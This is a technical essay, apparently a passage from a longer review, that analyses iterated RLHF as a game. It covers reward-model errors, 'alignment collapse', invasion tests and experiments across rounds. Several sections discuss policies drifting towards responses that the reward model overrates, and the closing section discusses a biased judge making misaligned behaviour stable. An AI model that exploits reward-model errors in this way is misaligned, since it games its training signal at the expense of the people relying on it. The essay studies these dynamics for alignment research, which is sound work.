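The paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength used here. With two-thirds majorities, a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, the threshold is $\beta = 0.096$. This is a quarter of the threshold for refitted scores, because the scores are four times as steep as the win rates. If the reference follows the policy completely, no penalty is strong enough.

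They also prove a guarantee that covers any preferences. The loop converges to a unique fixed point from every start if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\| < 1$$

where $P$ is the table of win rates between responses and the double bars give the most that the table, after subtracting one half from each entry, can stretch a vector. In the three-group cycle with $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, this requires $\beta$ to exceed about 0.144. The guarantee is therefore somewhat cautious, since small deviations already die out above 0.096.

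They simulated the updates on preference tables built from a public dataset, in which people scored responses on several qualities, to test whether oscillation occurs only in symmetrical cycles. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a win probability. In the 118 resulting tables that contained cycles, oscillation increased on average as $\alpha$ rose or the penalty weakened. Choosing the quality separately for each pair easily creates cycles, so the number of cyclic tables does not show how often real preferences cycle. The simulations also updated probabilities directly, without training a language model.

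The analysis above assumes that developers fit the reward model to only the latest batch of comparisons. If they refit it to all the comparisons collected so far, the swings should be slower, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data.

### Responses that nobody compares

As in the preference game, the cycle can stop at C because the policy almost never produces B. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that gives mostly C produces B less than once in a million responses, so raters would never see B in a realistic number of comparisons.

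The same thing can happen without a cycle. Suppose the true scores of three responses are 0, 1 and 3, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The reward model was trained on few examples of the third response and wrongly scores it at −1. With $\beta = 0.2$, training makes the second response dominant and reduces the third's probability to about one in a million. If developers then collect 10,000 comparisons (20,000 responses) from this policy, they have about a 2% chance of seeing the third response at all. With the correct score, training would have raised the third response's probability to 99.8%.

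Refitting therefore corrects scores that are too high much more reliably than scores that are too low. If the reward model overrates a poor response, training makes that response common, and raters mark it down in the next round. When a good response is underrated, training makes it rare, so the evidence that could correct its score disappears. The error can last indefinitely, even when the reward model could represent the right score and every rater's preferences are consistent.

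Sampling some responses from outside the current policy helps. If a tenth of the responses in this example came from the original policy, the third response would appear about 20 times among the 20,000. That is enough to tell that raters like it, but not to estimate its score precisely.

### Reward models with too little capacity

Even a response that raters see often can keep the wrong score if the reward model is too simple to represent their judgements. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a case in which responses are points in space and a linear reward model gives each response $y$ the score $w \cdot y$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Raters report each response's true quality as a number. The KL penalty becomes $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$, which grows with distance from the origin, and the best policy always gives the response $w/\beta$.

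In a two-dimensional version, suppose quality peaks at 10 at the point (3, 1) and falls to $10\,e^{-0.3 d^2}$ at distance $d$ from it, with $\beta = 0.2$. The reward model's initial weight vector $w$ points along the horizontal axis, so the policy's responses, and therefore all the data, lie on that axis. Gradient descent on the reward model's error changes $w$ only along the direction of the latest response, so $w$ gets longer or shorter but never turns towards the peak.

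With small steps and no other force on the weights, the loop settles at about (4.45, 0), where quality is 3.95. The reward model predicts exactly this quality, but the point (3, 0) on the same axis has a quality of 7.4. Other initial directions would have led to other resting points, none of them the peak.

The peak isn't a joint fixed point, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. The policy's best response is (3, 1) only if $w$ is (0.6, 0.2), and the reward model then predicts a quality of only 2 at that point. Refitting to the true value of 10 makes $w$ longer, which moves the policy outwards, past the peak. A linear function keeps increasing in the direction of its weights, so it can't represent a peak.

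### The term that standard training drops

Gauthier and colleagues trace such failures to something missing from the policy update. They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then gives its best reply. The policy, with weights $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, is the follower, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is its best fit to the data that the policy generates. If $J(\theta, \phi)$ is the policy's penalised reward, a leader that takes the refit into account maximises $J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

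$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Standard RLHF uses only the first part because it treats the reward model as frozen. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy's responses alters the policy's reward through the next refit of the reward model.

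They show that including it is equivalent to ordinary policy training on a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the response's influence, the direction in which the fitted weights would shift if the response became slightly more common in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of the weight change that would most increase the policy's average score. The extra term is therefore positive when making the response more common in the data would raise the policy's future scores.

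One might expect this to teach the policy to manipulate its reward model. But when raters report true quality $U$ and the reward model minimises squared error, their simplified version of the extra term is

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

which lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. There is also a more general reason why manipulation fails here. If the reward model can shift all its scores by a constant and nothing else constrains its weights, the best fit has an average error of zero on the policy's own responses. The average score after refitting then equals the average true quality, so a leader that anticipates the refit is maximising true quality minus the penalty. With pairwise comparisons this argument no longer holds exactly, because the fit matches average choice probabilities and leaves the level of the scores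 open.

In the two-dimensional example, the leader would choose a point near (2.9, 0.97), with a quality of 9.97 instead of 3.95. The refitted linear model gives higher scores to points further out, so standard training would move away from this point unless the correction remained part of the objective.

The steering term is zero when the reward model predicts every choice correctly. Such a model has no errors to correct, so making a response more common doesn't change the fit. Dropping the term therefore matters only when the reward model mispredicts some choices.

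### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" to describe a failure in which standard training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on these responses reinforces the errors. An appendix gives a slightly different, informal explanation, in which the reward model corrects its errors about the responses it is retrained on, but by then the policy has moved to others that the reward model also overrates. The errors persist in the first account and are replaced by new ones in the second, so a developer would look for different signs of each.

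A test of the idea used a small neural network as the reward model and points in ten dimensions as the responses. Standard training first approached the best point and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The correction in this test used the true quality of each response, which developers would not normally know.

Collapse depended strongly on the reward model's capacity. Standard training ended far from the best point when the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units each, but collapse largely disappeared, even without correction, when each layer had 256 units. Training on the full history also brought the policy close to the best point, whereas increasing the number of stored examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent collapse. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping all comparisons worked best in their simulated rounds with language models. Dropping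 the steering term is therefore not enough to cause collapse, and the problem lies more in small reward models and limited stored data than in iteration itself.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of downward curvature at every one. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction from the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. But without strong convexity, the full formula may not describe how the reward model would respond.

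### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tried the correction on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one with the highest score. Standard training used the reward model's score alone, while the two corrected versions added an estimate of the steering term. The relaxed correction calculated the reward model's error from the preferences of an oracle, a fixed model that stood in for human raters. The lookahead correction estimated the error from how the reward model's predictions had changed since its previous update, so it needed no extra judgements when choosing a response.

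Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The relaxed correction had the higher win rate, but it could use the oracle's evaluation of every candidate, which standard training could not. The lookahead correction is the fairer test, and its lead is 41 questions out of 817. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. These values reflect only the variation between questions. Each method had one training run, with the same random seed, so another run might have given a different result.

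The oracle is a further limitation because it was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model and rated each response by the probability it assigned to the text. A policy that satisfies this oracle therefore stays close to its starting point. Some of the benefit may come from that closeness, as it would with a stronger KL penalty, and the main comparison leaves out the untrained starting model. The judge was also instructed to penalise confident falsehoods, which could favour cautious answers. In the published examples, the model trained with the relaxed correction sometimes declined to answer questions it could have answered, such as what percentage of the brain people use.

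Training changed only the last layer of the reward model, which limited what the model could learn. The smaller experiment showed collapse under this condition. The language-model test compares only the final models, so it suggests that the correction can help but does not show that quality rose and then fell under standard training.

### Stable predictions and self-confirming ones

Machine learning already has a name for a model that is the best fit to the data it brings about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a model performatively stable. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest and thereby makes default more likely. If $D(\phi)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights $\phi$, a stable model satisfies

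$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss. In iterated RLHF, using a reward model means training a policy on it and collecting comparisons of that policy's responses. With a fixed reference policy, a positive KL penalty and full optimisation, each reward model leads to exactly one policy. A performatively stable reward model and its policy are then the same thing as a joint fixed point.

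The definition requires $D$ to stay fixed. If the reference follows the policy, or raters' standards shift, the same reward model can produce different data in different rounds, and the match no longer holds.

Performative prediction also has a general convergence result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, states that retraining converges to a unique stable point when $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the weights, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss gradient changes. In the three-group cycle, a weaker KL penalty raises the sensitivity, because a small change in scores then moves the policy, and hence the data, much further. The theorem gives no guarantee for neural reward models like the one above, whose loss curves downwards in some directions.

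A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which the only stable point has the highest possible loss on the data it brings about. This can happen even when retraining is guaranteed to converge. Choosing the model with the lowest loss on its own data would not suit RLHF either, because a reward model could achieve a low loss by steering the policy towards responses that raters judge predictably, whether or not those responses are good.

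Self-confirming equilibrium, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, describes the case of unsampled responses more precisely. In this equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. If we treat the reward model's scores as beliefs, the undervalued third response is an example, and so is the linear model that correctly predicts 3.95 for the only response in its data. The even mixture in the three-group cycle is performatively stable but not self-confirming, because the reward model predicts even odds for pairs that raters split two to one.

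### Why resistance to invasion is usually missing

Testing whether a joint fixed point is evolutionarily stable requires a version of the ESS for games with two roles, which biologists use for contests such as those between a territory's owner and an intruder. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that only strict equilibria qualify, meaning that each role's behaviour is the only best reply to the other's. Suppose owners have a second behaviour that does equally well against intruders. A mutant that adopts it ties with the residents. The usual tie-breaker compares how the two strategies do against mutants, but an owner only meets intruders, and the mutant behaves like a resident when it is an intruder. The tie therefore remains, so the original strategy is not an ESS.

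In iterated RLHF, the two roles are policy and reward model. The KL penalty gives the policy a unique best reply, but the reward model often has more than one, because its score for a response that never appears in the data can change without affecting the fit. Nothing in the loop opposes such changes. If the score drifts high enough, the next policy will start producing that response. The loop can therefore leave a resting point by chance, even if raters' preferences have not changed.

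The joint fixed points above differ in which kinds of stability they have:

| Joint fixed point | Returns after a small disturbance | Both best replies unique | Resists a rare challenger judged by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal case | yes | yes | yes, by true scores minus the penalty |
| Even mixture in the cycle, with an even reference | only if β > 0.385 | yes | yes, by win rates minus the penalty |
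| Undervalued response that is never sampled | yes, while it stays unsampled | no | no |
| Linear reward model | only along its own axis | no | no |

Reward models that differ only by a constant count as the same here. The even mixture is unusual because it satisfies Selten's condition but training can still move away from it. In games with finitely many options, a strict best reply stays best after a small disturbance. Here the policy can vary continuously, so a small change in the scores produces a different best reply, which may be further from the fixed point. Biologists make a similar distinction for continuous traits such as body size. A population with a certain body size may resist every mutant, even if a population that starts at a different body size would never evolve towards it.

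The last two rows are probably more common in practice, since a language model has far more possible responses than anyone can compare. The loop tests each policy only against alternatives scored by the current reward model, which is trained on the policy's own responses. In an invasion test, raters would judge the challenger directly. The undervalued response would pass, winning 88% of its comparisons with the policy's usual response.

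Letting the policy anticipate the refit doesn't guarantee resistance to invasion either, because a Stackelberg equilibrium is optimal only given the order of moves. Pásztor and colleagues study a different Stackelberg game, in which one policy, the leader, gives a response and a second, the follower, sees it and tries to give a better one. Suppose the groups in the three-way cycle make up 34%, 33% and 33% of raters. Without a KL penalty, the leader always gives A, the favourite of the largest group, because A's worst-case win rate is higher than B's or C's. The follower replies with C, which 66% of raters prefer to A.

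## What have experiments with repeated rounds shown?

Over repeated rounds of training, a policy can improve, settle, cycle or become resistant to invasion, and each outcome needs a different measurement. Comparing the policy with a fixed opponent shows whether it has improved, and comparing policies from distant rounds shows whether they cycle. Detecting settling requires measuring changes in the policy itself rather than in its score, and testing resistance to invasion requires introducing a rival policy. Most experiments so far measure improvement, and many stop after three or four rounds.

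### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues studied overoptimisation over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers, and its scores, called gold scores, served as the true standard. In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model chose between them. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

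Overoptimisation was severe in the first round. Once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, its gold score fell below zero. When the policy restarted from the same starting point in every round, its fourth-round gold score stayed positive at that divergence. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed from round to round, although some overoptimisation remained at the end. A comparison of the full score distributions instead of the averages showed that the two models' scores still grew further apart at large KL divergences in every round, most rapidly in the first.

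The gains flattened after about three rounds. The loop may have been settling, but the way the researchers pooled the data would also slow it down. In the best configuration, each round added 1,000 comparisons to a growing pool. New comparisons made up half the pool in the second round and only a quarter in the fourth, so the reward model would tend to change less each round, whatever the new policies were doing. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues conclude that the conditions for guaranteed convergence to a performatively stable point generally don't hold here. They tracked scores and the distance from the original policy, but not the distance between one round's policy and the next.

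Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had become less varied, which left later rounds less to select from. Policies that restarted improved every round with the same method of choosing data, so the difference came from the starting point. Policies that started from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights improved on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. A loop can therefore get stuck in a bad state even while developers keep refitting the reward model.

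These experiments could not have produced a preference cycle, because the simulated labeller gives each response a single score. The policy could still have exploited the small reward model's errors, as in alignment collapse, but the narrowing gap suggests that this problem lessened when the policy restarted each round.

### Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai and colleagues tested a method whose theory does allow for cycles. They ran Direct Nash Optimization in 2024 on two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with new prompts in each of three rounds. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with those of two fixed opponents, itself and an older version of GPT-4. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which use a regression to adjust for judges' tendency to favour longer answers:

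| Model and opponent | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama against GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama against older GPT-4 | 49.6% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 70.2% |
| Mistral against GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral against older GPT-4 | 18.4% | 33.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |

Both models improved but showed little sign of settling. Against GPT-4o, each gained more in the third round than in the second. Mistral's win rate against the older opponent did level off, so whether its policy seemed to have settled depended on the opponent. Its answers were still changing, with their average length growing from 1,375 characters before training to 2,424, 5,365 and finally 7,506. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the small Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o barely changed, from 40.0% in the second round to 40.1% in the third,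 but its answers still got longer.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once. GPT-4o also supplied model answers for training, rated the candidates, served as an opponent and judged the final test. Part of the gain may therefore come from answers resembling GPT-4o's own.

The results do not show that training approached a Nash equilibrium. The convergence guarantee assumes exact updates and applies to a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The practical method only approximates those updates, and the researchers tested individual policies, not the mixture. They also did not test preferences that form cycles.

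One of their side results may be a sign of frequency dependence. GPT-4o rated its own answer alongside five from the Llama model being trained, on a scale from 0 to 6. Over the three rounds, the average rating of GPT-4o's answers fell from 4.86 to 4.42 and then 4.26, while the Llama model's rose from 3.28 to 4.43 and 4.52. GPT-4o did not change between rounds, so its answers may have lost points because the answers next to them got better. But each round used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder. Researchers could settle this by having GPT-4o rate the same answers again next to responses from an earlier or later policy.

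### Why old comparisons should damp a chase

When developers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far, the policy in effect competes with an average of its past opponents. In the three-group cycle with two-thirds majorities, a policy that has just moved from A to C would move on to B if the reward model learned only from the latest batch. But against a pool that is half A and half C, C wins 58% of its comparisons, B 50% and A 42%, so the policy stays at C longer and the pool becomes more balanced before the policy moves on.

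In fictitious play, a similar rule from game theory, each player makes the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, though the players may keep switching their choices at longer and longer intervals.

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can make the latest policy settle too. As calculated earlier, refitting to the latest batch alone multiplies a small deviation from the even mixture by $0.385/\beta$ each round. The same approximation can be applied to a pool of equally large batches. Let $e_n$ be the pool's deviation from the even mixture after $n$ batches, and let $c = 0.385/\beta$. Adding another batch changes the size of the deviation by the factor

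$$\frac{|e_n|}{|e_{n-1}|} = \sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^2}$$

This is less than 1 once $n$ exceeds $(1 + c^2)/2$, so the deviation eventually shrinks for any positive penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, it grows until the seventh batch, to about four times its original size, before it shrinks. Refitting to the latest batch alone would multiply the deviation by nearly four in every round.

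With the latest batch alone, small deviations die out when $\beta$ is above 0.385. Partial pooling lowers this threshold but does not remove it. If each new batch makes up half the data and the weight of older batches halves every round, the threshold is 0.222.

The experiments agree that old data helps, but in the one by Wolf and colleagues, most of the benefit seems to come from having more data rather than from mixing rounds. Pooling all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons, while the one that used only the latest batch had learned from 1,000. A third version sampled from all the rounds but kept the total at 1,000, and it did only slightly better than the latest batch alone.

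Tsai and colleagues mixed a sample of older pairs into the training data, equal to at most 30% of the previous round's training pairs and 15% of those from the round before. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 44.9% with the older pairs and 35.0% in a matched run without them. The win rate without length control fell much less, from 45.1% to 41.6%, so most of the difference depends on the length adjustment. The researchers suggest that a model that no longer sees old pairs returns to behaviour that training had already penalised, but they looked only at total scores and did not check whether the old behaviour came back.

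Wu and colleagues keep earlier policies as opponents. After three rounds, their method won 52.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while a method that used only the current and original policies won 48.0%. But the labels in this version came from a reward model that gives each response a single score. Such scores can't produce a preference cycle, so damping one can't explain the lead.

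### Human raters over many versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series: 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared responses, reward models learned from their choices, and new versions produced the next conversations to annotate. From the eighth version on, the developers also compared new models in week-long tests on randomly chosen users.

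Before the public launch, annotators compared each new version with its predecessor and with GPT-4o. They preferred the new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, which alone would not rule out a cycle. But the win rate against GPT-4o, the fixed opponent, also rose steadily, from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 52.5% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 0.10 points. Four such steps, from the third version to the seventh, would raise the score by at most 0.40, and the rise against GPT-4o corresponds to 0.36. In a pure cycle, gains against a fixed opponent would not keep adding up. The series therefore looks more like progress than cycling, although one opponent and five versions can't exclude a slow cycle.

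The reward models predicted larger wins over the previous version than annotators reported, between 53.6% and 57.6%. After the launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, measured by how many people used the model and how much they used it. The exception was version 12, with usage per active user falling by 2.9%. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model had rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it had rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues blame the drop in usage on overfitting to the reward model.

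Engagement recovered in the next versions, but this does not show that the loop returns to a fixed point by itself. The developers had changed the procedure, aiming to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. Fine-tuning also starts from Llama 3.1 70B, so later versions did not have to inherit version 12's weights. The user tests compared new versions with previous ones, so they are weaker evidence against cycling than the comparisons with GPT-4o. More engagement doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

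### Training with preferences that can cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a preference model that adds two terms. One is the difference between the two responses' scores, as in Bradley-Terry, and the other depends on the particular pair and can represent cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They tested the model on a dataset they built, in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the model learned which response was dominant, then towards 100% as it learned the cycle. The plateau at 75% is expected because three of the six possible pairs include the dominant response, and guessing gets half of the other three right.

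This experiment tested the preference model, not how a policy behaves when trained on a cycle. A policy trained on these data would, in theory, settle, because the fourth response is a Condorcet winner. A better test would train a policy on only the three responses in the cycle, a dataset Huang and colleagues also constructed for the preference model.

They then trained language models for three rounds using a preference model fitted to ordinary comparison data. Their main method introduces the cyclic part gradually, raising its weight from 0 in the first round to 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight on the ordinary scores falls from 2 to 1.58. This gradual introduction makes a cycle less likely to appear in a short run. Another version, which gave both parts full weight from the start, had a length-controlled win rate of 43% on the standard chat test, compared with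 the main method's peak of 44.75%.

With a different preference model, the main method's Arena-Hard score peaked at 45.5% in the second round and then fell. The fall might be noise, overoptimisation or part of a cycle. Comparing the third-round policy directly with the first-round and original policies would help distinguish these explanations. The paper's convergence theorem would not help, because it concerns only the average policy.

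Three rounds are also very few for detecting a cycle. In the earlier example with full optimisation and a weak penalty, the policy goes from A to C to B and back to A in three rounds. With smaller steps, one cycle takes far longer, and a short run might cover only a part of it where scores rise. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which updates the policy and reward model in turn, reports that both were still improving in a second round, which is too early to tell where they would end up.

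### Testing for invasion

None of these experiments tests whether a rare alternative spreads in a settled policy. To test this, researchers could first train a policy until successive versions give nearly the same distribution of responses. They would then choose an alternative that a classifier can recognise, such as a different way of handling ambiguous questions, and fine-tune the policy to use it about 2% of the time. Finally, they would resume the original training procedure and measure how often the policy uses the alternative after every round.

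Suppose raters prefer the alternative to the usual response 60% of the time, training uses exact win rates and $\eta = 0.1$, and each step resets the reference policy. Theory then predicts that the alternative's log odds grow by 1 per step, taking its share from 2% to about 5%, 13% and 29% over three steps. With 5,000 independent samples, the standard error of a 2% share is about 0.2 percentage points, so researchers could detect this growth after one step.

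The KL penalty could make the test misleading. If a fixed reference policy gives the alternative a probability of only 0.1% and $\beta = 0.1$, training would reduce the seeded share from 2% to about 0.3%, even though most raters prefer the alternative. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a reference policy that also gives the alternative 2%. If its share grows only in the second version, the penalty kept it from spreading in the first, rather than raters' preferences.

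The test also needs controls, because the policy's responses all depend on the same weights. One copy of the policy should get the same amount of fine-tuning on its own ordinary responses. Another should be fine-tuned on an equally good rewording, to show how much a response's share drifts when raters are indifferent. Researchers could also add an alternative that raters clearly reject, to check that training removes it. Each control would need several random seeds.

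To find a cycle, researchers would introduce response C into a policy that gives mostly A, B into one that gives mostly C, and A into one that gives mostly B. If each introduced response spreads, none of the three is evolutionarily stable. Varying the starting shares of only two responses would not be enough, because the difference between their win rates against the mixture is the same at every share. If a response's growth did depend on its starting share, the cause would have to be something else, such as the reward model's errors.

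A small version would take modest computing time. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours per seed on one graphics processor to run four complete rounds, plus about 18 hours to score the results. Researchers would have to replace the single labeller in that study with judges whose combined preferences can cycle. For example, they could use three reward models, pick one at random for each comparison, and select prompts on which the models' rankings form a cycle.

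## What does an outside human standard change?

In the hawk-dove game, an animal's payoff depends on which opponents it meets. In RLHF, human raters can also apply a standard that the policy did not produce. If every response to a prompt cites the same invented court case, a rater who knows the law can still mark them all down. A critic could therefore argue that human judgement sets part of the reward from outside, whereas in a purely frequency-dependent game only the other types determine fitness. The human anchor is the part of the training signal that comes from human judgement and doesn't depend on the policy's current outputs.

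Whether the two cases differ depends on how much of a response's reward would stay the same if the policy's other responses changed. Outside influence alone does not separate them, because both have it. Even in pure win-rate training, raters decide how often each response beats each other response, and the policy's outputs determine only how much each comparison counts. In the hawk-dove game, the value of the resource and the cost of an injury likewise come from the environment, not from the mixture of types.

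### Nature has outside standards too

Most animals also live or die for reasons unrelated to contests with their own species. Suppose hawks survive cold winters better than doves, which adds $b$ to their payoff. In the earlier example, hawks and doves then do equally well when the share of hawks is $(1+b)/2$. An advantage of 0.2 raises the stable share of hawks from 50% to 60%, and an advantage of 1 or more raises it to 100%.

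Argasinski and Broom (2017), in *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics*, call the effect of such outside events background fitness. Background fitness that is the same for every type cancels out of the equation for the types' shares. It can still affect selection indirectly by changing the size of the population, but a policy has no equivalent of population size because its probabilities always add up to one.

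Background fitness affects selection when it differs between types. Barker-Clarke, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes*, separate a cell type's growth rate when it lives alone from the effect of living among other types. In their model, a population of mutants that grow faster alone by an amount $s$ can resist invasion by the original type only if that type gains less than $s$ from living among mutants. They applied the model to payoff tables from eight published experiments on microbes and cancer cells. Solitary growth rates decided the outcome in some cases and interactions did in others, sometimes reversing the advantage a type had when alone.

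The difference between iterated RLHF and natural selection is therefore one of degree.

### How strong the anchor has to be

A simple model makes the degree exact. Let $h(y)$ be a fixed human score for response $y$, and let the reward be

$$r(y) = (1-\lambda)\,h(y) + \lambda\,P(y \succ \pi)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the response's win rate against the current policy. When $\lambda = 0$, the score is the whole reward, as with a frozen reward model. When $\lambda = 1$, this is the preference game.

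In the three-group cycle, where two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a human score can still favour one response. Suppose the groups also rate each response from 0 to 1, and $h$ is the average:

| Group's ranking | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

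A leads by 0.1 because its supporters like it strongly, a difference that the win rates ignore.

Now suppose the policy gives only A, and a rare C appears. A ties with itself, so its win rate is 1/2, while C's is 2/3. A's reward exceeds C's by

$$0.1\,(1-\lambda) + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac23\right) = 0.1\,(1-\lambda) - \tfrac{\lambda}{6}$$

This is positive when $0.6\,(1-\lambda) > \lambda$, which gives $0.6 > 1.6\lambda$, or $\lambda < 3/8$. B cannot invade at any $\lambda$, because it has a lower score than A and loses to it. A alone is therefore an ESS when $\lambda$ is below 3/8, and C invades when $\lambda$ is above 3/8.

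More generally, if a response leads by $g$ in human score and its strongest rival beats it with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, it resists that rival when $\lambda < g/(g+m)$. The threshold depends on the units of the score. If the same raters used a scale from 0 to 10, A's lead would be 1 and the threshold would rise to 6/7. We can therefore judge the anchor's strength from $\lambda$ only if we know the scale of the scores.

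Above the threshold the cycle returns, but all three responses still earn the same reward at a certain mixture. At $\lambda = 1/2$ that mixture is 33% A, 13% B and 53% C. A's higher human score has not raised its share above a third, because the extra reward mostly benefits C, which beats A. Hawks, by contrast, become more common when winters favour them, so the effect of an outside advantage depends on the game.

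The mixture is not an ESS, and under the replicator equation the policy circles it without getting closer. Subtracting the opponent's human score from every payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the dynamics, so the earlier results for zero-sum games apply. A fixed score can stop a cycle by making one response strong enough to beat all the others, but it doesn't gradually damp the cycle as a KL penalty does.

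### A stable answer can be a bad one

The calculation holds even if the human score is wrong. Suppose the first group rates A at 0.9 because it sounds authoritative, but misses a serious error in it. The threshold is still 3/8. Giving more weight to the human score only makes the bad answer harder to displace, and at $\lambda = 0$ no rival can displace it.

Even with accurate ratings, people could disagree about whether A should be the stable response. It has the highest average rating, but two thirds of raters would choose C over it. The model shows which response will persist for a given weight on each standard, but not which standard is better.

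### Mattsson's model of a biased judge

The most direct published model of RLHF as an evolutionary game also makes the result depend on the judge. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, considers two populations of model instances. Each instance behaves in either an aligned or a misaligned way, and a judge compares one response from each population. If only one is aligned, the judge picks it except for an error rate $\varepsilon$. The first model's chances of being picked are:

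| | Second model aligned | Second model misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| First model aligned | $a$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |
| First model misaligned | $\varepsilon$ | $c$ |

The second model gets the remaining probability in each case. The replicator equation then changes the share of aligned behaviour in each population.

For an unbiased judge, $a$ and $c$ are about one half. Aligned behaviour then has the higher payoff whatever the other model does, so both populations reach a stable state in which they are aligned. The values $a$ and $c$ matter because the outside standard does not decide the comparisons they describe. As Mattsson points out, if two answers to a maths problem are both correct, choosing between them reinforces something other than correctness, such as brevity or an authoritative tone.

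According to Mattsson, if the judge is biased towards the second model strongly enough that both $a$ and $c$ are below $\varepsilon$, the first model is misaligned and the second aligned in the stable state. The payoff table supports a slightly different condition, $a < \varepsilon < c$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $a = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, the first model wins 5% of comparisons against an aligned rival if it is aligned and 10% if it is misaligned, so it stays misaligned. The second model wins 90% by staying aligned and would win only 50% if it became misaligned.

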